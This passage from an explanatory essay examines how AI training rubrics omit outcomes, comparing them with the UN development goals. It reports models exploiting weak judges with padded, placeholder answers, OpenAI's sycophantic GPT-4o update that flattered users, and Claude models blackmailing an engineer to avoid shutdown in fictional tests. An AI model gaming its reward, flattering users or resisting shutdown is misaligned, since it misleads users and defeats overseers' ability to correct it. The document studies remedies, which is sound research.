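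The instructions for the comparison without the rubric also told the three models to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. That is sensible for judging medical answers, but it made them more likely to prefer the original model. By contrast, the HealthBench score, which is based on the doctors' criteria, rose from 21 to 32 per cent with the strong judge. But those criteria also mostly reward content, so the higher score doesn't settle whether the trained model is better.

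Training also improved some of the listed criteria much more than others.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of rubric weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49% | 21% | 34% |
| A list of items | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| Clear style or format | 11% | 54% | 60% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8% | 26% | 60% |
| Leaving something out | 5% | 59% | 53% |
| No errors | 4% | 36% | 39% |
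| Mention of a topic | 3% | 35% | 58% |

Specific facts carried about six times as much weight as disclaimers but improved by about a third as much, so the weights don't explain which criteria improved most. A more likely reason is that a model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer, whereas each specific fact has to be right for its question. The share of disclaimer criteria met more than doubled, yet the safety rating hardly changed. This narrowing resembles the MDGs' progress in enrolling children who then learned little.

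These results come from one training run for each combination of subject and judge, and AI models did all the judging. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the three models' use of rubrics against medical and science experts and found reasonable agreement, but they did not check the ratings without a rubric in the same way.

### How much of the harm was exploitation

Mahmoud and colleagues can partly separate neglect from exploitation, because their strong and weak judges used the same rubrics. They counted how often all three commercial models rejected the credit that a model had just begun to receive for a criterion. In medicine, the share of rejected credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only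 one.

Using a stronger judge also prevented much of the loss in quality. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. More than half of the loss with the weak judge was therefore exploitation or depended on it. The loss that remained with the strong judge is the best available estimate of neglect, though it is probably a little high because that judge still made mistakes.

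In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model every 20 steps during training, using both the cheap judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much. On difficult HealthBench questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31 to about 28 per cent, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600.

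Most of that rise and fall is probably exploitation of the judge, although it resembles the pattern that theory predicts for omitted outcomes. Yang and colleagues' cheap judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, HealthBench scores also peaked and then fell with that judge, but with the strong judge they rose until about step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

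Late in training, the answers in Yang and colleagues' study were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Such answers can fool a cheap judge and leave less room for useful content, so the two failures can come from the same pattern of writing. Rewarding a different random selection of criteria at each step reduced the decline.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study exploitation more directly by planting known biases in a judge and tracking when a model starts to use them. A similar experiment could test for neglect by removing a criterion from the training rubric and still measuring how well the model meets it. Gunjal and colleagues came close when they removed the pitfalls, but they compared only overall scores.

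### When unlisted abilities improved

Training on a list has also improved abilities outside it. After training on rubrics for written answers, Gunjal and colleagues' models did better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best version scored 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric, and it also beat the original model. The training didn't include multiple-choice questions, but the rubrics partly covered scientific accuracy, since their essential criteria often stated the right answer.

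Mahmoud and colleagues' higher HealthBench scores are another gain outside the training rubrics, and their safety rating on the benchmark held steady. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment that combined a reward for correct answers on some problems with rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone, which suggests the two kinds of training helped each other.

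Losses outnumber gains in these studies, but it is unknown whether they are more common in general. Several of the researchers set out to find harm, as the title *The Hallucination Tax* suggests. Most researchers don't look for side effects of either kind. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that researchers measured a quality they weren't trying to improve in only 15 of its 124 studies. In the security studies, no researchers reported how fast or readable the code was. The three main rubric studies also share several researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, so they are not fully independent.

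### How the five predictions fared

**The evidence partly supports the prediction that competing outcomes fall and complements rise.** Declining to answer, which competes directly with guessing, fell sharply when only correct answers earned a reward. Conciseness, which competes with covering more points, also fell. The gains in other omitted outcomes are consistent with those outcomes being complements, but nobody classified the outcomes as competing or complementary before training. A proper test would classify them first, because researchers who do so after seeing the results can make any result fit the theory.

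The evidence supports the claim that harm grows with optimisation pressure, but with a large qualification. Longer training reduced variety, and quality often rose before it fell. But the clearest rise and fall, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, largely disappeared with a better judge, so it is stronger evidence that models exploit a judge's flaws than that they neglect what the criteria omit. The experiments on problem selection also show that more training doesn't necessarily reduce variety if the problems are hard enough.

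**The idea that other sources of good behaviour reduce neglect is largely untested.** The cleanest test would vary how strongly the reward drives a model while keeping the rubric fixed, but none of these experiments did that. Mahmoud and colleagues' training included a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, and conciseness still fell by almost three points on a seven-point scale. A stronger penalty might have protected conciseness, but the research on variety suggests that the kind of penalty matters too.

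**Developers plausibly discover unmeasured neglect late, but this is untested.** The 109 code studies that measured only their intended improvement could not have found side effects on other qualities. That shows how neglect could go unnoticed, but not how much there was or how long it took to find. A proper test would need records of when a fault entered a model and when someone first measured it.

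**One detailed experiment supports the claim that models pursue a long list of criteria selectively.** The model improved far more on disclaimers than on specific facts, even though disclaimers carried much less weight. This fits a model learning the easiest criteria first, but nobody has tested that explanation by making a criterion easier or harder while keeping its weight the same. Gunjal and colleagues' longer rubric still produced a better overall score than the short one, so a model can benefit from extra items even if it pursues the list selectively.

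## How to revise a specification once neglect is visible

A *specification* is the written or coded statement of what a government, agency or AI system is meant to achieve. AI developers can revise one far faster than the United Nations could revise its development goals, but they still have to notice the neglect and find its cause before choosing a remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI had to do this publicly, for a fault visible to hundreds of millions of people.

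### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

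OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

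Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the model liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the gap was in the tests, not the written aims. The Millennium Declaration likewise named equality as a value, but the MDGs set no target for it.

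Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead. The model was flattering the users who liked it, so their approval was poor evidence against the testers' impression.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how widespread reports soon emerged that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

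OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that problems such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality could block a release, even if nobody could measure them exactly and users liked the model. It had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. OpenAI's account, published a week after the release, includes no experiment, such as training the same model with and without the clicks, that would separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

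### From a complaint to a cause

A developer who suspects neglect can work through five steps:

1. Look for the neglect in held-out measures, complaints and the impressions of people who use the system.
2. Compare the model with a version trained without the suspected reward, to see whether the omitted outcome got worse or only improved more slowly.
3. Find what the listed and omitted outcomes are competing for.
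4. Choose a remedy that acts on that cause.
5. Check the remedy on measures that nobody used to design it.

The second step can keep a developer from making an unnecessary repair. The updated GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous version, which suggests absolute harm. The quality of AI-written code, by contrast, seems to have improved, but more slowly than test scores, so weakening the reward for passing tests might slow progress on both.

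The third step is less obvious for a model than for a ministry, because the scarce resource is rarely money. It may be answer length, the weight of a reward signal or the share of training examples. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how to look for a bad incentive before any training. The study edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with a medical rubric. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than rewording an answer did. Those results were enough to guess that training on the rubric would favour naming items over keeping the most important advice.

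Sometimes a behaviour is neglected because training didn't cover it, not because other targets competed with it. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, it had spread from training on other skills, or safety training had missed such situations. They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. Further reinforcement learning made the model behave better, which counts against the idea that the rewards were encouraging blackmail. Reweighting the rewards would therefore have done little, so the researchers looked for training that covered a wider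 range of situations.

### Adding a criterion

The simplest remedy is to reward the omitted outcome. Models rewarded only for correct answers, for example, learn to guess instead of admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A model that is right gets 1 if it was certain and 0.75 if its confidence was 0.5. A model that is wrong loses 1 if it was certain and almost nothing if it admitted that it was guessing.

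Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

That second property depends on both the reward for correctness and the way forecasts are graded. The Brier penalty works well alongside the reward for correctness, but if it were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Some other standard ways to grade forecasts fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has an even chance of being right averages about −0.19 in total if the model states 50% confidence, while an answer certain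 to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

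| | Before training | Reward for correctness | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Similar questions: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other questions: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new criterion nearly removed the error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. The ordinary reward also reduced the error there, presumably because the model was right more often and so had more reason to be confident. It made calibration worse only on the other questions, where accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tested only on the training subject would have missed the harm.

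Holmstrom and Milgrom's alternative was to split the job between two agents. Damani and colleagues tried something similar by training a second model to judge how likely the first one's answers were to be right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on similar questions and 0.24 on the others, nearly as low as with the combined reward. But this approach requires training and running two large models.

The repair had side effects too. In a separate experiment on maths, some preliminary training on written analyses of uncertainty gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 47.8 per cent before any training to 43.8 per cent. Even the better-calibrated version remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

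### Letting the list change during training

Some problems appear only during training, so a developer can't write criteria for them in advance. For example, models trained on rubrics may begin to praise their own answers with lines such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which can mislead the judge. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) let another model add criteria to the rubric at every training step.

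For each question, their method compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the model in training and one from an earlier version. A separate model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per question. Many concerned evidence, practicality or padding, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration" that would have improved the medical rubrics.

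Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error that omissions cause in a training update is at most the total weight of the omitted criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. If two omitted criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the heavier one lowers this limit by 60 per cent. The proof assumes that people want what the new criterion describes. A mistaken criterion would add its own error.

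They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often a judge preferred its answers to a comparison model's on two public tests.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
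| Human-written, plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Human-written, plus new criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The changing rubric beat the human-written one by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 2.4 after scores were adjusted for length. On the adjusted measure, it also scored about the same as a fixed list of general requirements. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from longer answers, which judges tend to like. The Arena-Hard result is better evidence that changing the rubric helped.

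In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. They first trained it on questions about scientific papers, using one general rubric for all of them. The score on a test of such questions rose from 73.4 to 80.6, while scores on three tests of other kinds of research fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. When they used a separate rubric for each question, based on a web search, the first score rose to 82.8 and the other three scores fell less.

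They then let the rubrics change. At each step, a second model wrote criteria for strengths that the rubric had missed and for new bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. Training with these changing rubrics did up to 2 points better than training with the search-based ones alone, and the gap widened over time.

To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues drop any changing criterion on which all of the model's answers get the same score, and keep those that separate the answers most. This makes sense for training because a criterion that scores every answer equally can't show which one to prefer. But the rule also drops a criterion that every answer fails, which may describe exactly what the model is neglecting. Dropping a criterion that every answer passes removes the protection against a later decline. The original search-based criteria stay on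 the list throughout, which limits the danger.

Several methods try to make revision more disciplined. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the model, because a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training and too easy later. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria, but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One AI model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion, and another confirms the fault. In one example, a rubric asked only for the capital of France, so an answer could get full marks for naming Paris and placing it in Asia. A third model then repairs the rubric, and the repair is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to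 seven rounds.

Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 training comparisons. The method can find only faults that its own models can detect, so it would probably miss an omission that they all share.

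### Setting a floor, or a limit on training

A developer who doesn't know the right weight for an omitted outcome may still know the minimum acceptable level. In the earlier example, a ministry with a budget of 100 spent only 20 on the omitted service, for a true value of 13.42. A rule that it spend at least 35 there can be set without knowing that the best amount is 50, and it raises true value to 13.98, about three quarters of the way from 13.42 to the maximum of 14.14.

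Rubrics usually have no such floor, because the judge adds up the marks. A medical answer can miss the one urgent decision and make up the lost marks with easy advice about rest and fluids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and awarding a group's marks only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its marks.

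Suppose a group contains three equally weighted criteria, two of them easy to meet. An answer that meets only those two gets two thirds of the group's marks if the marks are added up, but none if the group is scored all or nothing. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the model scores higher by completing one group than by meeting only the easy criteria in several.

The experiment measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by doctors). One of the doctors' criteria asks whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI model scored the answers.

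| Qwen model with 4 billion parameters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with marks added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with groups and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness while raising coverage further. The wording of the criteria explains only part of this, since grouping the original criteria unchanged recovered about a third of the loss. But the model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than before training. Marks still add up across groups, so a model can fail one group entirely and make up for it in another.

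Cutting the answers by 42 per cent did not change how appropriate they were, because a short answer can also omit the urgent decision, so length was not the main problem. Training the model to imitate good answers, without reinforcement learning, made its answers more appropriate than the original model's. But the retrained model scored about 5 points lower on a science test and 6 lower on a medical exam, so this remedy also omitted some outcomes.

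Limiting how far training moves a model was less effective. In the experiment, stronger penalties for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only once the model had stopped learning. The penalty applies to every change, good or bad, so it is a poor way to protect one particular quality.

Stopping training early is another limit, but the developer has to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They collect the model's answers when it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods converge as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges, using the same rubric, gave the model its highest score.

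The signal is useful when the judge is weak, because a weak judge's scores keep rising after real progress has stopped. It doesn't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### Replacing the measure

When a measure captures too little of what people want, replacing it may be better than correcting it. Passing a project's tests is a poor measure of code, since METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would add the change to the project. Epoch AI describes version 1.1 as combining tests that the model can't see with a rubric written by the project's maintainers. A high score on this kind of benchmark is better evidence that code is ready to use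 than a high score on automatic tests alone.

The better measure takes a lot of labor. Cognition says that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first version, or over 6,000 hours for its 150 tasks. That much work is feasible for a test but not for the tens of thousands of problems in a typical training run. Maintainers also disagree about what to accept, and they rejected about a third of the human-written changes in METR's study. FrontierCode can show that models neglect readable code, but nobody has yet shown that training on such a measure fixes the neglect.

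### Giving reasons as well as rules

Every remedy so far depends on somebody listing the right things. Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes how Claude should act and explains why, in the hope that the model will apply the reasons to cases nobody listed.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea on the blackmail problem. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, each with an example of the AI behaving well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. With new examples, in which the AI faced the same kind of dilemma but also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets showed good behaviour, so this is fairly direct evidence that the reasons helped.

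The rate fell to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data of this kind. A very different dataset, in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude drafted each reply in that dataset and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained using the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

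In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the documents were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say the method does not replace good rewards, and they don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

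OpenAI had less success. Its study *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained two versions of a model, one on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about badly behaved ones. The effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and the two versions behaved much the same on more realistic tests. These results don't directly conflict with Anthropic's, because the documents differed, but they suggest that reading about good behaviour is not enough by itself. Anthropic's 2026 study *Model Spec Midtraining* reports a better result from teaching models the content of their specification before the rest of alignment training.

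Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic don't fully understand why their methods work, and they can't rule out that Claude would still take harmful action in some situations they haven't tested. Training that includes reasons seems to generalize further than training on examples alone, but developers still have to check where it stops working.

The evidence is strongest for adding a criterion, because Damani and colleagues tested their models on six sets of questions outside the training data. It is much weaker for replacing the measure, which has so far improved testing more than training. A new criterion is the natural one to try first when a developer can name and score what was omitted. Giving reasons is more useful when the developer can name only a few examples of a wider problem.

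### What revision can cost

Adding a criterion can create a new omission, as when the maths model became better calibrated but less accurate. Developers therefore need to measure more than the quality they are repairing. When Yang and colleagues tested their remedy for exploitation, they also tracked the full training score, because a remedy that only slows the model's learning can appear to prevent harm.

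Adding criteria to a list does not always weaken performance on the existing ones. The expert rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' study averaged 18 criteria, so if all had equal weight, eight more would cut each one's share from 5.6 to 3.8 per cent. Yet when the researchers scored the finished models only on the human-written criteria, the score rose from 39.2 to 41.5 per cent. The new criteria must have helped the models meet the old ones, or at least distracted little from them. The result might not hold for a list of 100 criteria.

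Frequent changes to a rubric make scores hard to compare, since a higher score may only mean an easier rubric. They can also mean that the model is trained toward a target that keeps changing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, revise the rubric writer only when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers, and return to training the model when the revisions stop helping. This seems more sensible than revising on a fixed timetable, though a rubric can distinguish well between answers and still omit something important. Keeping the tests fixed while the training rubric changes would let a developer compare results over time.

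The hardest problem is that a measure is no longer held out once a developer trains on it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, makes this point about the blackmail test. Training on similar cases improves the score without making the model much safer elsewhere, so developers can no longer use the score to detect problems there.

A measure also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose a remedy, even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless remedies, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 64 per cent. The developer needs another measure that played no part in the choice, preferably one that tests the same quality in a different form. Kutasov and colleagues used their audits for this. Such measures will run out if developers keep using them to make decisions, so somebody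 has to keep writing new ones.

### What carries over from the development goals

Experience with the development goals suggests that complaints should be taken seriously before the data arrive. Women's health groups saw what was missing from the MDGs before the UN had published them, and OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong before the release. But complaints are less dependable when the neglected outcome is something people don't want at the time. Few users will complain that a chatbot agrees with them too much, and some will give it a thumbs-up.

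An outcome added to the list also needs resources. The 2007 additions did best where money and supporters were already in place. For a model, the resource is often training data. Most of Shi and colleagues' models learned to say "I don't know" only when enough of their training problems were unanswerable.

Fukuda-Parr and Yamin's advice to use different lists for different purposes applies even better to AI. A developer can train on a long, changing rubric, test on a fixed set of measures and publish a short statement of principles. Governments found it difficult to keep the lists separate because a minister who knows how the UN will judge a country can work towards that measure. A developer can keep the tests out of training, as long as the people who choose the rewards don't use the test results to do so.

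The case for a short list applies poorly to AI training. Vandemoortele wanted the MDGs to be brief so that politicians and journalists would remember them, but a training program can easily use 100 criteria. The experts who revise SDG indicators leave the targets alone to protect a bargain among governments. A developer has no such bargain to protect, so it can change the reward, the weights and the tests in the same week.

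That freedom is also dangerous, because a developer can drop a criterion without telling anybody. The UN had to publish each change to its list, so outsiders could see it and object. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed.
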